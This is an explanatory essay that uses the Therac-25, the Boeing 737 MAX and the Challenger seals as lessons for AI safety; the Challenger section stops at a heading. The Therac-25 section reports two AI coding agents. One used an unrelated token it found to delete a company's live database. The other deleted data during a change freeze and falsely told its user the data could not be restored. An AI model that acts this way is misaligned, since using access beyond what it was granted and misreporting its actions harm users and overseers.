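# Therac-25, the Boeing 737 MAX and Challenger as Lessons for AI Safety

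## Reliable parts and safe systems: the Therac-25

Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite three engineering disasters. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive radiation overdoses. At least three died from the effects. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Each disaster has become the standard example of a lesson these writers want their field to learn. They use the Therac-25 to argue that reliable parts do not make a safe system, the 737 MAX to argue that people are a weak backup for automation, and Challenger to show how organisations come to accept warning signs.

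The idea associated with the Therac-25 comes from system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, maker and regulator. In this field, an accident, or loss, is an event that causes harm the system's designers meant to avoid, such as an overdose. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident if conditions are bad enough. The main hazard on the Therac-25 was a high-current beam ready to fire while the equipment meant to make it safe was out of place. Designers cannot control who is on the treatment table, but they can try to keep the machine out of this hazardous state. A component is one part of the system, such as a switch, a program or an operator, and its reliability is how consistently it meets its specification. An interlock is a device that physically or logically blocks a dangerous action unless set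 conditions hold, such as a circuit that keeps the beam off until the equipment is in position.

### From the Therac-20 to the Therac-25

The standard account of the accidents is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, and Clark Turner, a lawyer then studying under her, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

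The Therac-25 treated tumours in two ways. For shallow tissue, it used accelerated electrons directly, and scanning magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped flattener. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment. A rotating turntable carried both sets of equipment. In its third position, it held a mirror and a light for aligning the patient, and the designers expected no beam there.

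Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built the earlier Therac-20 with a French partner, CGR, by adding a computer for convenience to an accelerator that already worked without one. They kept the accelerator's safety hardware, including independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that guarded against unsafe operation. AECL then designed the Therac-25 by itself, around the computer, and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. Software now both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

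A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code for the older Therac-6. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20. It tested the software mostly as part of the complete machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing but, when they pressed him, explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

Operators learned to expect interruptions. Many faults put the machine into a "treatment pause", and the operator could resume by pressing the P key, up to five times. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator later testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

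### The fault at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation; a whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it.) The operator typed "x" for X-ray, the mode most patients needed, then noticed the mistake and went back to change it to "e" for electron. She pressed return through the remaining fields, saw "beam ready" and turned the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. Its display showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed P to resume treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock from the first dose and was getting up from the table when the second hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor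 was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later.

The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when concurrent tasks run in a certain order. Several tasks in the Therac-25 software ran side by side and communicated through shared variables. The keyboard task stored the chosen mode and energy in one of these variables. Another task read half of that variable and turned the turntable to match. A data-entry routine read the other half, looked up the beam settings, then called a subroutine that took about 8 seconds to set the bending magnets.

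The program should have checked for edits during those 8 seconds, but it did so only while a certain flag was on. The delay routine ran once for each magnet and switched the flag off at the end of its first run, so the program missed any edits after that point. Another variable recorded that data entry was complete once the cursor had reached the bottom line of the screen, and it kept that value even if the cursor moved back up. If an operator reached the bottom, went back to change "x" to "e" and returned within about 8 seconds, the turntable was therefore set for electrons while the beam was set for X-rays. No routine compared the two settings, and the screen showed the corrected prescription.

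The beam was so dense that it saturated the chambers measuring the dose, and they gave a low reading. The display therefore showed the operator an underdose when the patient had received a massive overdose.

The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, had the machine tested, but AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. Hager and the operator then worked through her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It appeared only when the typing was fast enough, and Hager had to practise to reach that speed. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, and Hager told him he needed to type faster.

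### The fault at Yakima

The last accident, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987, came from a different error in the code. The operator had put the turntable in the mirror position to check the patient's alignment and then gave the "set" command to return it for treatment. While the machine waited in its set-up phase, a routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable each time. The program checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

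The operator gave the command at such a moment. The machine fired at full energy with the turntable still in the mirror position, and the console displayed no dose. After a pause, the operator pressed P. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April from complications related to the overdose, though he already had terminal cancer. AECL repaired the software by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one to it.

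### Why the bugs were not the whole cause

The best evidence comes from the older Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, worked with one that students used to learn radiation therapy. Its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class began, then gave no trouble for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Texas, Borger found that certain ways of editing a prescription blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same bug. The bug had killed patients in Tyler, but on the Therac-20 it was only a nuisance because independent circuits kept the beam off.

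The comparison also shows why reusing software in a new setting is dangerous. Hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 had been catching the software's errors, so the machine's clean record made its routines look safer than they were. The interlocks also hid the fault until injuries from the Therac-25 prompted Borger to look for it.

AECL's risk analysis could not have revealed the problem because it left out any programming errors that remained after testing. In March 1983 the company drew up a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, with a probability for each. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. It still gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹,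 or one in a hundred billion, and "computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. The eleven machines in use produced six overdoses within twenty months.

Hospital staff's trust in a second number led more directly to harm. In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped repeatedly and displayed "no dose", and the operator kept pressing P to proceed. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the failure, suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, and redesigned that part. It then told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, while admitting to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff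 considered whether her heating pad had caused it and ruled that out. They did not suspect the accelerator, and the hospital's physicist later said this was because of AECL's claim of a five-order-of-magnitude improvement.

AECL also wrote to the hospital in Yakima in February 1986 that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. An AECL engineer reportedly gave the same assurance after the first accident in Tyler, and the center there returned the machine to service four days before the second accident.

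A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent sensor for the turntable in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator requested one in November, but AECL did not install it. The regulator also wanted dose-rate faults to force a full shutdown. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. After the accidents in Tyler, AECL first responded with a letter telling clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the hazard.

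The final repairs of 1987 included the turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler, which clinics had not yet received, would have prevented the second Yakima accident. The manufacturer's claim is plausible because a circuit that reacts to the beam works regardless of which bug caused the excessive radiation.

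### The lessons, and the case for better code

Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They say safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used". Software is one component of that system, and designers should not let its failure alone cause an accident. They also recommend that manufacturers build in audit trails, investigate every hint of an accident and distrust risk figures that leave out whatever is hard to quantify.

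They acknowledge gaps in their evidence. They had no detailed information about AECL's software development, management or quality control, and inferred most of it from correspondence and other sources. The programmer never gave testimony. They could not establish which software errors, if any, caused the first three accidents, and the doses are estimates. Their judgements about AECL's internal practices are therefore less certain than the point about interlocks, which rests on a documented comparison between two machines.

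The Therac-25 is a poor example of reliable parts adding up to an unsafe machine, because its software was not reliable in any ordinary sense. Both known faults were small programming mistakes, and correct code would have prevented the two Tyler accidents and the last one at Yakima. A sceptic can therefore fairly object that better code would have been enough. But the case does show that the same flawed component can be harmless in one system and lethal in another.

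The advice to write better code has a serious weakness, though, because nobody knows when the last bug is gone. Fixing the Tyler fault left the Yakima fault in place, and both required such exact timing that machines had run for thousands of hours without either one appearing. Edward Miller of the FDA wrote after the repairs that the agency could not be certain all such software problems had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

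Code can also correctly implement a bad specification. In *The Therac-25*, a review of the field thirty years later, Leveson (2017) wrote that almost all software-related accidents have involved flawed requirements, which makes the Therac-25's coding errors unusual. Audit trails had become common by then, but companies were still replacing hardware backups with software, assuming that reused software was safe, and blaming operators for problems caused by poor design. In every accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to argue that the accident could not happen.

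That observation comes from accidents alone, so it cannot show how often such assessments are right. Leveson also cites, as a success, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. The navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had lost none in the programme since. But many things changed with SUBSAFE, so the record does not show how much that rule contributed.

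### What AI writers take from it

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The central one is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Others are that probabilities may be a poor way to express risk, that operators' errors reflect their environment, that systems drift towards higher risk, and that blame hinders learning. Dobbe recommends looking for hazards in the software, people and institutions as a whole, then setting constraints to prevent them.

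One of his tools, a list of four requirements for control, fits the Therac-25 closely. A program or person controlling a process needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of it. At Tyler, the saturated chambers could not measure the dose correctly, and the beam settings no longer matched the turntable.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses the same argument to criticize model evaluation, the practice of testing an AI model by itself. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do great harm when malicious people use it. An imperfect weather model can be safe in aviation because crews have live measurements and training for sudden changes. A model's test scores therefore do not establish that a product built on it is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise finds that AI developers routinely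 confuse safety with functionality.

Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He argues that safety requirements come from a particular use, which a general-purpose model does not have. That is a good reason to reject a safety certificate for a model alone, but it does not rule out a safe product built on such a model, as his own weather example suggests. Test scores also remain useful evidence of how often the surrounding system will have to cope with a mistake. In the 2022 chapter, Dobbe warns that it would be naive to expect these methods to carry over straightforwardly to AI.

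### An AI agent and a missing delay

An incident in April 2026 illustrates this argument. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full control of the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. With one command, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the next morning rental firms had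 customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

Railway's API executed the command immediately. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have been delayed for 48 hours, and the customer could have undone it in that time. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway acknowledged the difference in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reported that the company had since recovered all the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions made through the API, to protect against "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

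This case closely resembles that of the two Therac machines, since two routes led to the same dangerous action and only one had a safeguard. The interface also fits the slogan better than the Therac-25 does, because it did what its specification required. Its designers wrote the specification for scripts whose authors knew what they were deleting, and Railway kept it when AI agents began to use the same route.

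Crane and Abdelwahab both have a stake in the story, and they disagree about parts of it. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the option was not obvious when creating a token. They agree that the deletion was immediate and irreversible, which is what matters here. The agent's written "confession", which Crane quotes, is weaker evidence because a language model's later explanation may not describe what caused its action. The confession quoted a rule against destructive commands, but that rule mentioned only commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code. The model might also have failed to follow a broader rule, whereas the delay applies to every deletion.

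Crane had expected people to say he should have used a better model, and pointed out that he was paying for the best one on sale. A better model would make such mistakes rarer, but a model that made one destructive error per million tasks would still be expected to make about ten errors over ten million tasks.

Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) described a similar case that preceded PocketOS. An agent from the software company Replit deleted live data belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development and live databases, improving recovery tools and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

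## People as the backup for automation: the Boeing 737 MAX

Designers who leave out a technical safeguard sometimes rely on a person instead, as Boeing did on the 737 MAX. Boeing's safety analysis explicitly assumed that if a new piece of flight-control software activated when it should not, the pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

### What MCAS was for and how it worked

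In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and chose to modify its 737 rather than design a new airliner. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The new engines were too large to fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In this position they tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), which could lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. They also made the control column go slack in one test manoeuvre, in a way that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not allow.

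Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes its logic. MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. If the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This made sense if the reading was correct, because the plane would still be close to a stall. But if the sensor was stuck on a high value, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after each correction by the pilots.

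The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. That sensor was a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone can cause an accident.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. It originally worked only at high speeds, required both a high G-force and a high angle of attack, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked the plane's handling near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The delivered version no longer used the G-force reading, which a broken angle-of-attack sensor could not have falsified.

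### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off for Jakarta in a 737 MAX with a newly fitted left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. The airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The pilots countered this and several further movements before they noticed that the plane was trimming itself. The captain flipped two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and left it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to Jakarta, turning the trim wheel by hand.

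After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light, but the log did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the defect entry was incomplete and that the fault remained.

A different crew flew the same plane out of Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the first officer asked controllers to confirm the plane's altitude and later its speed. When the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They countered it again, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the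 nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots applied nose-up trim each time but did not fully counter the last few movements. The plane hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two unopposed activations made the control column too heavy to move.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. This crew had more information than the Lion Air crew, because after that crash the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual. It described how a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down movements, and it included an instruction to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian pilots used them after MCAS had activated twice. But the plane was still trimmed nose-down, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' own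 electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data show two brief nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the trim motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the plane dived into the ground with 157 people on board.

### The assumption in the hazard rating

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the moving trim wheel or the heavier column, treat the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they had trained for, and respond in about four seconds. This confidence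 in the pilots lowered the rating, so Boeing did not have to add a second sensor that would have made their help unnecessary.

Boeing used a simulator to test its assumption that pilots would respond promptly, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a broken sensor, so the test pilots faced no stick shaker and no conflicting speed and altitude readings. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might set off before counting on a prompt response. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, looked for studies behind the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times and found none.

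Boeing also had a warning from its own staff. In a simulator session in 2012, one test pilot, with a colleague's help, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that not all pilots would react quickly enough. According to the House Committee, Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and investigators found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The test involved a steep turn and the weaker early version of MCAS, so its results can't be used to predict what would happen in an ordinary climb. Still, an experienced pilot had missed the four-second mark even without distracting false alarms.

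Other engineers asked about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activations in 2016. Boeing later said its experts had considered a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could handle it with familiar techniques.

### What Boeing told pilots and the regulator

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and employees at the meeting decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. Dennis Muilenburg, then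 Boeing's chief executive, later defended the omission as a way to give pilots only the information they needed to fly.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work, which made it harder for the agency to catch the problem. By November 2016, Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA were handling 79 of the 91 certification plans. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed that approval to Boeing in the last months before certification. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the expanded system many times, and FAA staff did observe it in test flights. The international panel concluded that the information had reached disconnected groups within the agency, so nobody there could easily see what the whole system did.

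MCAS also looked familiar because Boeing had already put a system of the same name on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The panel concluded that these differences should have led Boeing to present MCAS on the 737 MAX as new. As with the software that AECL carried over to the Therac-25, the earlier system's good record depended on protections that the new machine lacked.

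After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the plane keep flying and relied on its new instructions to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said at a hearing in December 2019 that this decision assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds. The agency was again relying on the human backup that had already failed, and the Ethiopian crash followed about three months after the estimate.

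Boeing eventually changed MCAS itself so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't override it with the column.

### How much the crews and mechanics contributed

Indonesian investigators found fault with others as well as Boeing. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reported that they listed nine contributing factors, which Euronews (2019) summarised as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and because the log was incomplete, the next crew did not know what had happened the night before. The investigators also found that the pilots of flight 610 had managed the checklists and their communication poorly, and that similar weaknesses had appeared in their training.

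Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, gave a single probable cause, which was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS in response to false sensor data. The NTSB objected that MCAS alone had not made the plane unrecoverable and that the crew's handling should have been listed among the causes. When Ethiopia left these comments out of its report, the NTSB (2022) published them itself. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, also objected. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had contributed more to the accident sequence than the design had.

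These objections have merit. The Ethiopian pilots left the engines at high power, and the growing speed made the trim wheel harder to turn by hand. They could also have used the electric trim to level the plane before cutting off the motor, as the FAA's instructions noted. The first Lion Air crew showed that pilots could survive the fault.

Three crews faced the MCAS malfunction in service, and only one landed safely. That is too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but enough to show that Boeing should not have treated a quick and correct response as routine. Design flaws and pilot error can both have contributed to a crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes John Lauber, a former NTSB member, who said investigators should have explored why the crew "failed to take meaningful action". The answer would help cockpit designers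 as much as pilot trainers.

### Knowledge, time and a means to act

A person can serve as a backup for automation only if that person knows what the automation is doing, has time to respond and has a control that works. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots knew to cut off the trim motor, but they had to do it amid false alarms, and it disabled the electric trim they most needed. The crew that landed safely had time to experiment, and they cut off the motor while the plane was still manageable.

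*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people who back up automation tend to lack what they need. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which usually includes emergencies. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill, and people are bad at watching for events that almost never happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need help, may need the greatest investment in training. Only part of this applies to the 737 MAX. Boeing did leave the crew to handle a sensor failure that its software did not check for. But boredom at the controls was not the problem, because MCAS acted while pilots were flying by hand.

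In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the blame for a system's failure tends to fall on a human operator who had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. The term is a warning about how people assign responsibility, and it does not imply that operators never make mistakes. The NTSB's criticism of the Ethiopian crew would fit it only if that criticism served to excuse the design, and the agency had already faulted Boeing's assumptions in 2019.

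### What writers on AI take from it

Two radiologists, John Mongan and Marc Kohli, drew five lessons for their own field in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Life* (2020), which Diagnostic Imaging summarised:

- A malfunctioning AI tool can create new dangers, and does not merely take away the tool's benefits. If a program that sorts scans by urgency reads the scale backwards, the sickest patients wait longest.
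- Hospitals should test the whole installed system, including its inputs, and alert staff to inconsistent data as a standard feature.
- Everyone whose work the tool affects should know about it and receive training.
- A tool that acts without human involvement should announce what it is doing and have a quick off switch.
- Regulation is necessary but may not be enough, especially when regulators delegate reviews to companies with a conflict of interest.

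Boeing's planes had cutout switches, and the Ethiopian crew used them, although the magazine's summary implies that the planes had no off switch. The advice to have an off switch is incomplete, because the switch is a safeguard only if the person can still manage once the automation has stopped. A hospital therefore needs to keep staff who can read scans unaided. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a perspective that draws on the experience of clinicians and aviation experts, recommends a minimum amount of unaided practice for this reason, along with training on realistic failures.

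Newer experiments support the concern. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to about 45%. The researchers planted far more errors than a good product would make, so the results show how well people catch mistakes but not how many patients would be harmed.

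There is also some evidence that skills fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was observational, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop.

Human oversight can still help. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. This weakens the case for using people as a check on systems that outperform them.

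MCAS was a fixed rule that compared a few readings with a threshold and learned nothing from data, so a sceptic may object that it was not AI and that none of this follows from the 737 MAX. AI incident trackers nevertheless list the crashes. The OECD's incident monitor has a machine-written entry, *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes*, which classes MCAS as AI because it made automated decisions from sensor data, a criterion that a thermostat also meets. The AI Incident Database includes a 2019 essay whose author argued that MCAS needed a kind of artificial intelligence that did not yet exist, which is closer to a reason for leaving the crashes out.

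The objection shows that the label is wrong and that the crashes are not evidence of how AI models fail. The point about human backups still holds, because it concerns what the person knows and can do. If anything, a fixed rule is easier for a person to back up. Boeing's engineers could have written down exactly when MCAS would act and given pilots a drill for it, which nobody can do as completely for a large AI model.

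### The strike on a school in Minab

A 2026 case shows how little the assurance that "a human makes the final decision" can establish. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system with AI features, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that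 he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

If a person did approve the target, they were a real safeguard only if they could see how old the intelligence was, had time to question it, and could stop the strike without having to prove the system wrong. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent on each approval can't be calculated from that rate, because many people may have been working at once and planners may have reviewed some targets long before. If the building's record was out of date, a slower process without AI might have led to the same mistake. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

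## Normalization of deviance: the Challenger launch

The Lion Air crew who landed safely the night before the first 737 MAX crash had survived a near miss. NASA had several years of near misses before it lost Challenger on 28 January 1986. Its engineers examined most of them, and its managers concluded each time that the shuttle could fly.

### How damage became acceptable

Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. Thiokol and NASA expected putty to keep hot gas from touching either ring.

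The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to a 1977 pressure test. The designers had expected the joint to close as the pressure rose, but it opened slightly. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

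On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall did not log the damage in its problem-tracking system or raise it at the top-level review for the next flight. A year later, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and it reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. NASA's rules required such a system to survive one failure, so the joint needed a waiver, which officials signed in March 1983. Several managers still believed the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

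After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. Marshall therefore recorded that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". The original design had allowed no erosion, but Marshall now accepted it with a margin of about 5%.

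NASA's safety check made the damage more common. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the rings, and they raised the pressure because the putty could hide a faulty seal. The air blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes focused hot gas on the primary ring. In the rocket nozzle joints, damage occurred on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection and accepted the erosion to keep the check reliable.

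Two flights in 1985 should have undermined this reasoning. In January the shuttle flew with its seals at 53°F, the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past the primary rings in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". After an April flight, engineers found a nozzle joint whose primary ring had never sealed. The ring had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring also eroded somewhat, but it held the gas.

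Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which formally marks a problem that someone must resolve or explain before the next flight. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger. He blamed the failed ring on a leak check done at too low a pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to him that the result also cast doubt on the erosion calculation for the main joints.

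That year Thiokol also tested how well a compressed ring followed the metal as a gap opened. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had still not regained it when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July that a similar failure in a main joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals, but the task force moved slowly, and one manager began a progress report with "HELP!"

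In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol proposed closing this one. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the request, why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

### The teleconference

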